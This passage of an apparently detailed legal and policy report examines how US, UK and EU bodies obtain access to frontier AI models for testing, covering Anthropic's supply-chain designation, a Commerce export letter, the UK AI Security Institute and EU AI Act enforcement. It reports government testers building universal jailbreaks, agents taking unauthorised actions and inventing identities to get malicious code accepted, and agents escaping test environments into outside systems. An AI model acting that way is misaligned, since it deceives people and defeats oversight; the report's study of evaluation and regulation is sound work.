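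The judges drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the Washington majority, which pointed out that Anthropic had promoted AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when he refused the clause. Lin thought the new factor was the publicity. Officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk designation after the press reported on the dispute, and they punished the company the day after Amodei's public statement.

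The courts also applied different legal tests. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's action, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The Washington judges required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

Anthropic's refusal probably triggered the government's action, and anger at the publicity probably made it broader. The refusal is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin said the department was free to do. It does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the Army should not buy it. It is also hard to reconcile with news reports, cited by Lin, that the NSA began using Mythos in April, since the NSA is part of the department that had just excluded Anthropic.

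The Washington ruling could give an evaluation body leverage. If a department may exclude a supplier because it cannot be sure how the supplier's model will behave, it could make a similar finding about a developer that refuses to let anyone test its model. The finding would still have to fit the statute's definition of a risk, and it would affect only government buying.

### The export letter of 12 June

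On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for a named item or recipient. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export.

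Another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users access the models' full cyber capabilities. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models.

Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone worldwide. Guessing at users' nationalities was risky because a wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The restriction formally covered only foreigners, but it also cut off every American customer without the government having to claim any power over domestic sales.

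Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not address Fable 5, so the licence requirement for that model remained in force. By November the public could use Anthropic's Fable models again.

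### Whether using a model is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls the export of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. People who use Fable send requests to a model whose weights stay on a server. For years the department held that a foreigner's remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It published opinions saying so in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and cloud companies rely on them.

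Commerce could reply that a model's answer may be an export. If a model writes working attack code for a user in Beijing, useful technical information has crossed a border. This argument is reasonable for particular answers, but it does little to justify controlling all use of Fable, which also does ordinary tasks such as writing speeches.

It is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no such item, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. President Biden's abandoned rule on AI exports had covered only the weights.

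Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it cannot do so now. The bill is modest evidence that the department lacks this power, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing powers. The department's published opinions weaken the government's position more than the bill does.

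### Whether the letter's grounds fit the statute

The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section expressly mentions telling one company that it needs a licence, which helps the government. But those controls are for technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The government could argue that an interim control must come before that process to be useful in an emergency. A company could answer that Congress allowed quick controls only on technologies that had already been through it.

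The second ground was a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this some factual basis. The letter's scope is much harder to defend because it covered every foreigner in every country, including allies. Is-informed letters normally name particular counterparties, such as Chinese chipmakers that a supplier must not serve without a licence. Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

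Commerce might say it had no narrower option, because a Russian intelligence officer can sign up from Canada with a false name. That would be a reason to require identity checks, which Anthropic could probably have built with a few weeks' warning.

### How far courts can review the letter

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's authority. The suit starts at a disadvantage because Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts set aside arbitrary or unauthorized decisions. Lin relied on that part in finding that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily. The exemption also removes the bars on unsupported sanctions and unauthorized demands for information.

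One of the two remaining kinds of claim is an ultra vires claim, for which a company must usually show that officials broke a clear and specific limit. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a Xinjiang textile maker on that basis after the department restricted exports to it. Legion could argue that the Act plainly covers only exports and that its staff were not receiving any. The department would reply that the meaning of "export" is debatable, and an arguable mistake is normally not enough for an ultra vires claim.

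Legion might also argue that if using Fable is not an export, the department was not acting under the Act and the exemption does not apply. Accepting that argument would leave very little of the exemption, since almost any challenger could make a similar one, though a judge might still find it appealing.

Constitutional claims are the better route for a developer. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's licence requirement for publishing encryption code abroad. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in 1999 that the requirement violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. Anthropic could also argue that the letter continued the retaliation Lin had found.

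It is reasonable to suspect retaliation, and Just Security reports that some observers wondered whether the government was targeting Anthropic after the supply chain designation. But the evidence is weaker than it was for the events of February. The letter was a response to a specific security report, and Lutnick partly relaxed it within two weeks. OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 release that month, although it did so in response to a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's.

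### What evaluators got out of it

Neither the designation nor the export letter gave an evaluation body any model or document it did not already have. Mayer Brown's account of the 26 June exemption describes who could use Mythos 5 but does not mention a testing requirement.

The government got access to Anthropic's models by buying them and by asking. The Pentagon tested Claude Gov before each deployment because it was the customer. In April, while the two sides were in litigation, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. Hegseth's threats did not get him the contract clause he wanted.

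Export law could help evaluators more than it did in June. The Commerce Department routinely attaches conditions to export licences, so it could require CAISI to test a model before a developer gets one. The Export Control Reform Act also lets officials demand records and sworn testimony to enforce the controls, and unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, it does not expire on 11 December. If courts accept that letting a foreigner use a model is an export, the department would have a reason to ask what each new model can do before deciding who needs a licence. A developer could avoid the controls by having no foreign users and no foreign staff, but none of the leading companies is close to that.

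## The UK AI Security Institute

By April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, although it has no legal power over the companies that build them. Like CAISI, it depends on their consent, and most of them are under a foreign government's jurisdiction.

### How ministers created it

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. In November it turned the taskforce's research team into a permanent institute, according to the UK government's founding paper. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its actions are legally the minister's.

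A British department can do more without legislation than an American agency, which has only the powers Congress gives it. The Crown is a legal person, and courts have generally accepted that ministers can do many ordinary things on its behalf, such as signing contracts, without an act of Parliament. Lawyers disagree about how far this freedom extends, but it clearly covers running a laboratory. The Science and Technology Act 1965 also lets ministers spend money on scientific research, and Parliament votes the department's funds each year.

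Ministers can change the institute as easily as they created it. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute through a written statement. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described its remit as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. A later minister could merge or close the institute without a vote in Parliament.

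Ministers cannot use these ordinary powers to give orders to the public. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1610), Sir Edward Coke and other judges advised that King James I could not create a new offence by proclamation. A ministerial order requiring developers to submit their models would fail for the same reason.

### What developers have let it do

Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access", and in the institute's founding paper, the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. By the end of that year, however, the institute and CAISI had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

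Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the figure of more than 30 models in a written answer on 28 April 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the institute's findings led to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* supports him, describing blind spots that government testers found in the company's filters. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) until it became universal, meaning it worked across many kinds of request. Anthropic has an interest in praising the partnership, but its account of who found the faults is fairly credible because the faults are in its own product.

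Developers have sometimes given the institute much more than a customer gets. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it does not sell, and internal security information. In December 2025 the institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It is hard to know how often a developer refuses part of a request, because the terms are mostly private.

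In its first trends report, in December 2025, the institute found that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

In July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The institute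 published these results even though they embarrassed a developer and raised questions about its own test design, which is some evidence that depending on developers' goodwill has not made it reluctant to publish unfavourable findings.

### Early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 for general use and lifted some of them in Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release. By then both models were offline because of the US Commerce Department's export letter, so neither Anthropic nor the institute could offer British users access to them.

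In the same debate, a peer claimed that the institute had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released "the model" regardless. The peer asked for a law letting the institute delay or prevent dangerous launches. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister did not dispute the claim. She replied that the government had advised companies on cyber defence and that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors.

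The part of the claim about cyberattacks is well supported. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that the institute tested the final launch version of Fable and bypassed its cyber safeguards within hours, then extended the method to longer tasks over about two days. The article does not support the part about dangerous substances.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have waited. The institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would stop all releases. It is more useful to ask how much skill the bypass took and how much damage it allowed. Voluntary access let the institute warn of the weakness and advise on these questions, but it gave the government no control over Anthropic's response.

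### The September refusal

Three months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without warning the institute or letting it test the model first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic gave no public explanation. It may have been following a White House request that month to keep new models from the institute until US reviews had finished, although the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time. The July findings about Mythos 5 may also have soured relations, but there is no public evidence that they did.

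Anthropic had broken no law, so the Cabinet Office said little in reply except that the institute continued to work closely with the company.

### Entick v Carrington

In November 1762 four of the king's messengers, including Nathan Carrington, forced their way into the London house of John Entick, who wrote for the opposition paper *The Monitor*. They carried a warrant from Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, and spent four hours breaking open boxes and taking papers. Entick sued them for trespass. The messengers argued that secretaries of state had issued such warrants for decades, and that governments need them to deal with sedition.

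Lord Camden, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, rejected both arguments in *Entick v Carrington* (1765). He held that every entry onto private property was a trespass unless some law excused it. "If it is law, it will be found in our books," he said. The messengers could not point to a statute or an established rule of common law that excused their entry, so Entick won £300.

Entick v Carrington limits executive power in English law much as the steel seizure case does in American law. An institute official who copied a model's weights from a London office against the developer's wishes would be in Carrington's position, and a letter from the technology secretary would be no defence. The official would probably also commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

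Entick's case, however, restricts officials only when they interfere with someone's property. In *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), an antiques dealer complained that the police had tapped his telephone without statutory authority. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against him because the Post Office had made the recording on its own equipment and nobody had trespassed. The European Court of Human Rights later found that English law on tapping was too unclear, and Parliament passed a statute in 1985. Since the Human Rights Act 1998, officials have needed a clear legal basis for intruding on privacy as well as on property.

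The institute can therefore use a public chatbot within its terms of service, publish what it finds and send a developer any question, but the developer does not have to answer.

British regulators with statutory powers can go further. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to run a test and let officials watch the results remotely in real time. Ofcom can use this power only to carry out its duties under the act, which concern illegal content and children's safety, not a model's general ability to break into networks. Narayan also told MPs and peers in February 2026 that the act did not cover some chatbots, and that ministers were seeking powers to bring them in.

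### Datafin and the Takeover Panel

A body with no statutory basis can have considerable influence in Britain. The Takeover Panel, which City of London institutions set up in 1968 to police company takeovers, had neither a statute nor contracts with the companies it supervised. It wrote its own code and ruled on who had broken it. A bidder that ignored the Panel risked action by the Stock Exchange, professional bodies and the government department that licensed share dealers.

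In 1986 the company Datafin was competing to buy the printing firm McCorquodale. It complained that its rival, Norton Opax, had broken the code by working with another investor. The Panel dismissed the complaint, and Datafin asked for judicial review, the procedure by which courts check whether public bodies have acted lawfully. The Panel answered that it was a private body whose authority came from consent.

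In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions. Sir John Donaldson said the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support", but he looked at what it did rather than how it was created. It performed a public function, the government relied on it, and companies had no real choice but to submit to it. Datafin still lost, because the Panel had not acted unlawfully. The court said it would normally let the Panel's decisions stand and give guidance only for later cases, so that nobody could use litigation to stall a bid.

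The *Datafin* ruling made the Panel answerable to the courts without adding to its powers. The institute is already answerable to the courts because it is part of a government department, though a judge might consider its technical advice too minor to review. *Datafin* would matter more if banks, insurers or government buyers began refusing models that the institute had criticised. A developer could then argue that an unfair report had real consequences, whatever the institute's formal status, and ask a court to examine how officials reached their findings.

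### How the Panel got its powers

The Panel operated without a statute for almost 40 years. Parliament gave it a statutory basis in Part 28 of the Companies Act 2006, because a 2004 European directive required each member state to have a takeover supervisor with adequate legal powers. Section 947 lets the Panel demand documents and information by written notice, and section 955 lets it ask a court to enforce its rules and demands.

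The Panel first went to court in 2017. It had ordered Dave King, chairman of Rangers football club's parent company, to offer to buy out other shareholders because he and his associates had together bought more than 30% of the shares. King did not make the offer, and that December Scotland's Court of Session ordered him to.

The Panel had therefore used its new enforcement power about once in a decade. It kept its staff, its code and its practice of settling questions by telephone, and the statute mattered when somebody refused outright. This is the best British evidence that a cooperative body can gain compulsory power without losing cooperation. The comparison has one large weakness, which is that anyone who wants to buy a British company has to deal with the British rules, whereas an American developer could launch its model in other countries first.

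### The Post Office Horizon inquiry

The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system gained its powers in less than two weeks. Faults in Horizon had made it look as though money was missing from local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. In September 2020 the government set up an inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, but did not give it the power to summon witnesses. The main group of victims refused to take part, partly for that reason.

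On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. On 19 May the minister responsible, Paul Scully, announced that the inquiry would become statutory, which it did on 1 June. Williams could now order people to give evidence and produce documents, and anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse would commit a crime. He needed those powers because the Post Office repeatedly disclosed documents late, and in July 2023 he said he would back his demands with the threat of criminal sanctions.

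Scully could act quickly because Parliament had already passed section 15 of the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets a minister convert an existing inquiry into a statutory one by giving notice. No similar act exists for the institute, and the 2005 act would not suit routine testing because it covers particular events that have caused, or could cause, public concern.

The Inquiries Act 2005 could be useful after an AI disaster. Section 21 lets the chairman of a statutory inquiry require a person to produce any "thing" under their control for "inspection, examination or testing". That wording fits an AI model better than the wording of the American statutes. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had helped to carry out the attack, and he ordered an urgent investigation and an expert review.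 If he had instead set up an inquiry under the 2005 act, its chairman could have demanded the tools' logs from a developer in Britain.

These powers are harder to use against developers abroad, and the servers and staff behind most leading models are in the United States. During the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, which had the same powers, several French employees of the cladding maker Arconic refused to give evidence, citing a French law, and the inquiry could not compel them.

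### The promised AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that in early 2025, replying to a committee of MPs, the new government agreed that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult on rules for frontier developers. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

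That second promise was more modest than it sounded. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening the institute's "voluntary collaboration role". An act can name, fund and permanently establish a body without giving it the power to demand anything. Kyle had gone further in November 2024, when he said the bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

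Ministers then became vaguer. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In February 2026 Narayan told a Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry that he saw no reason to reform the institute's design but would keep the question under review (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). By 8 July he was saying that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

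Pressure grew over the same months. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. This is a weak argument for giving testers more access, because the harm became obvious only through how people used the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research group, made a more precise case on 13 July, calling for a dedicated regulator able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's complaint as a gap between identifying AI risks and preventing them. On 16 July a minister told the Lords that the government would "legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief.

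At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan gave a new reason for not hurrying to legislate. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. Training on unlicensed material can expose a company to a civil claim from the owners, but it is not generally a crime. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not cover models that companies train in America and sell to British users.

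Burnham, who became prime minister in July, sounded more alarmed than his ministers had. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter in which the institute warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

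His remedy was mostly international. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, and one of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. When asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

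An international agreement would not remove the need for a bill. A treaty does not change UK law until Parliament legislates, and a G20 compact would probably not be a treaty. Even if Burnham got everything he wanted in November 2027, developers could still refuse the institute access.

### The case for relying on consent

Jonathan Reynolds made the government's most practical argument in December, when he said that Britain might lose its access to frontier models if it imposed a legal duty. In February Narayan described the institute's access to models before release as unparalleled in the world, and said he had seen nothing to suggest that changing the institute's design would improve it. Until September the record supported him, since the institute had seen Mythos 5 and Fable 5 early with no threat behind the request.

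A company may show its weaknesses to scientists who cannot punish it but hide them from a regulator who can. To address this concern, Ritchie proposes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute and the regulator be kept separate, with strict limits on what they share. He notes that financial services faced the same problem decades ago. Under this arrangement, the regulator would need to obtain for itself some of what the institute already knew.

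Ritchie also doubts that goodwill will last. The institute offers developers free expert testing, which appeals to them while its reports are mostly helpful. But a company that learns of a serious flaw and releases the model anyway could be more exposed to a negligence claim than one that never sought testing. This reason to avoid testing grows stronger as models become more dangerous.

The threat to withdraw from Britain deserves some scepticism. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices there. A company that left would give up a rich market to avoid a few weeks of testing that it already accepts voluntarily. The EU AI Office has legal powers over the same companies, and their response to it should soon provide better evidence. For now, the risk of withdrawal seems real under a heavy licensing system but fairly small under a power that officials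 would use only after a company refused to cooperate.

Such a power would also achieve less than its supporters suggest. Parliament could realistically make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but that condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations. It would have covered Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, which would have let the institute examine most of what it missed. An act could also require access to the version without safeguards, but if a company's servers were in the United States, enforcement would depend on how much the company valued its British business.

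British law could not overrule a request from the White House. In July the Commons science committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee might have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 if Washington was the obstacle. If Anthropic made the decision itself, access would have required either a law or a change of mind by the company.

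## The EU AI Office and other bodies with a statute behind them

The European Commission, the EU's executive, also created the EU's AI Office by its own decision, but a few months later the EU's legislature passed the AI Act, which gave the Office power to penalize developers that refuse its demands. Since August 2026, those developers have risked fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue.

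### From a decision to an act

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* predates the AI Act by nearly five months. It placed the Office inside the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. The Commission can organise its own departments, much as a British minister can, but the decision alone could not oblige a company to respond to the Office.

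The AI Act gave the Commission the powers needed to compel access and information. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces the Act's definition, under which every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A developer that refuses the Office is therefore refusing the Commission, which has fined large companies under competition law for decades.

The Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). It imposes its heaviest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting duty.

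### One demand, from request to fine

Suppose the Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe could help criminals break into hospital networks, and the developer has not shown how it tested for this.

The Office can start with an informal "structured dialogue", but it does not have to. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the technical documents that the Act already requires developers to keep on how they trained and tested the model, and any other information it needs to assess whether the company is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

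The company can object that a question has nothing to do with compliance, and it can probably also refuse to admit that it broke the law. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and facts but cannot compel such an admission.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also test a model without asking questions first if it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert.

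Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, is much more specific. Officials may ask for the weights, the servers that run the model, the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running, and every level of access that the company's own staff have. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they run. CAISI and UK AISI can get this white-box access only if a developer agrees.

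The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision has to list the tools, components and conditions in advance. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider their dealings with the developer over at least the previous 12 months and check that they can keep the developer's secrets. The developer can object to an expert it considers biased.

A developer might still argue that the regulation goes too far, because the Act mentions source code and not weights. An implementing regulation can only carry out the law it rests on, which is close to the principle Chrysler relied on in 1979. The Commission probably has the better argument, because source code without weights cannot reproduce a model's behaviour, so an evaluator limited to code would learn very little about what the model can do. Evaluators also need not copy the weights to have access to them,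 and a company could ask them to work on its own machines.

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can request safety measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can also ask the company to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The article requires these market restrictions to be "necessary and appropriate" but does not require an evaluation first. A company may avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

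Providers also have procedural rights that the Act borrows from a 2019 regulation on product checks, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under that regulation, officials must give reasons for their decisions and normally allow a company at least 10 working days to respond before deciding.

Articles 91 to 93 use the word "requests", but under *Article 101* the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, misleads officials, withholds access or fails to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, whereas the maximum under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million.

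Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can generally see the rest of the file unredacted. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, though each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

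None of the four articles lets officials enter a data centre and take the model, so a developer that would rather pay a fine or leave the European market can still refuse.

### Stopping a model before the case begins

The procedural regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Act's four articles do not mention this power. The Commission may use it only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

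A developer could plausibly object that the Commission gave itself the power to impose an emergency ban. The Act required it to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and an emergency ban does not safeguard the company. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal.

It also has a helpful precedent in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), where the Court of Justice let the Commission order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that a final decision might otherwise come too late to be useful. American courts have lately been much less willing to accept agencies' claims to implied powers.

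### What began on 2 August 2026

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, as scheduled. The procedural regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, had raised some doubt about the timetable. It delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's official text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and as of 27 July 2026 it marks none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

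The Omnibus extended the Office's reach by putting it in charge of AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, officials can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Inspecting a chatbot could presumably reveal a good deal about the underlying model.

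In its guidance to companies, the European Commission played down the change. Most developers of the most advanced models had signed the Code of Practice, and the Office had been holding technical talks with them for a year. It preferred to continue these talks and intended to use its powers where talks were not enough.

### The first requests

The Office first used its powers about three weeks later. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents model developers before the Office.

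One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts, and how the companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. No American evaluation body has sent developers compulsory questions like these since Biden's survey in 2024.

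The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company. Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 does not let companies ignore requests about models, so a company that treated its letter as optional would be taking a considerable risk.

During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

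On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had answered the first questions and had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission did not have complete information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

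The Commission may open formal proceedings next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It has not announced a fine, a recall or a compulsory evaluation of any model, so Articles 92, 93 and 101 remain untested. But in September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

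### Models that are not on the market

The agent cases could lead to the first serious legal fight over these powers, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the escapes fall outside the Act altogether. A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

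That reading makes sense for an escaped agent, but it also means the Office will not demand access to a model that stays in its developer's laboratory, the kind that pre-deployment testing is meant to catch. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another theory, that the incidents show the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the courts accepted it, the Office could ask far more about unreleased models.

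In spring 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model without success, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported. OpenAI offered the AI Office access to a comparable cyber model. Regnier told reporters that once the enforcement powers started, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

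Anthropic then invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use the model, but the American export letter delayed this. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to access. By September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

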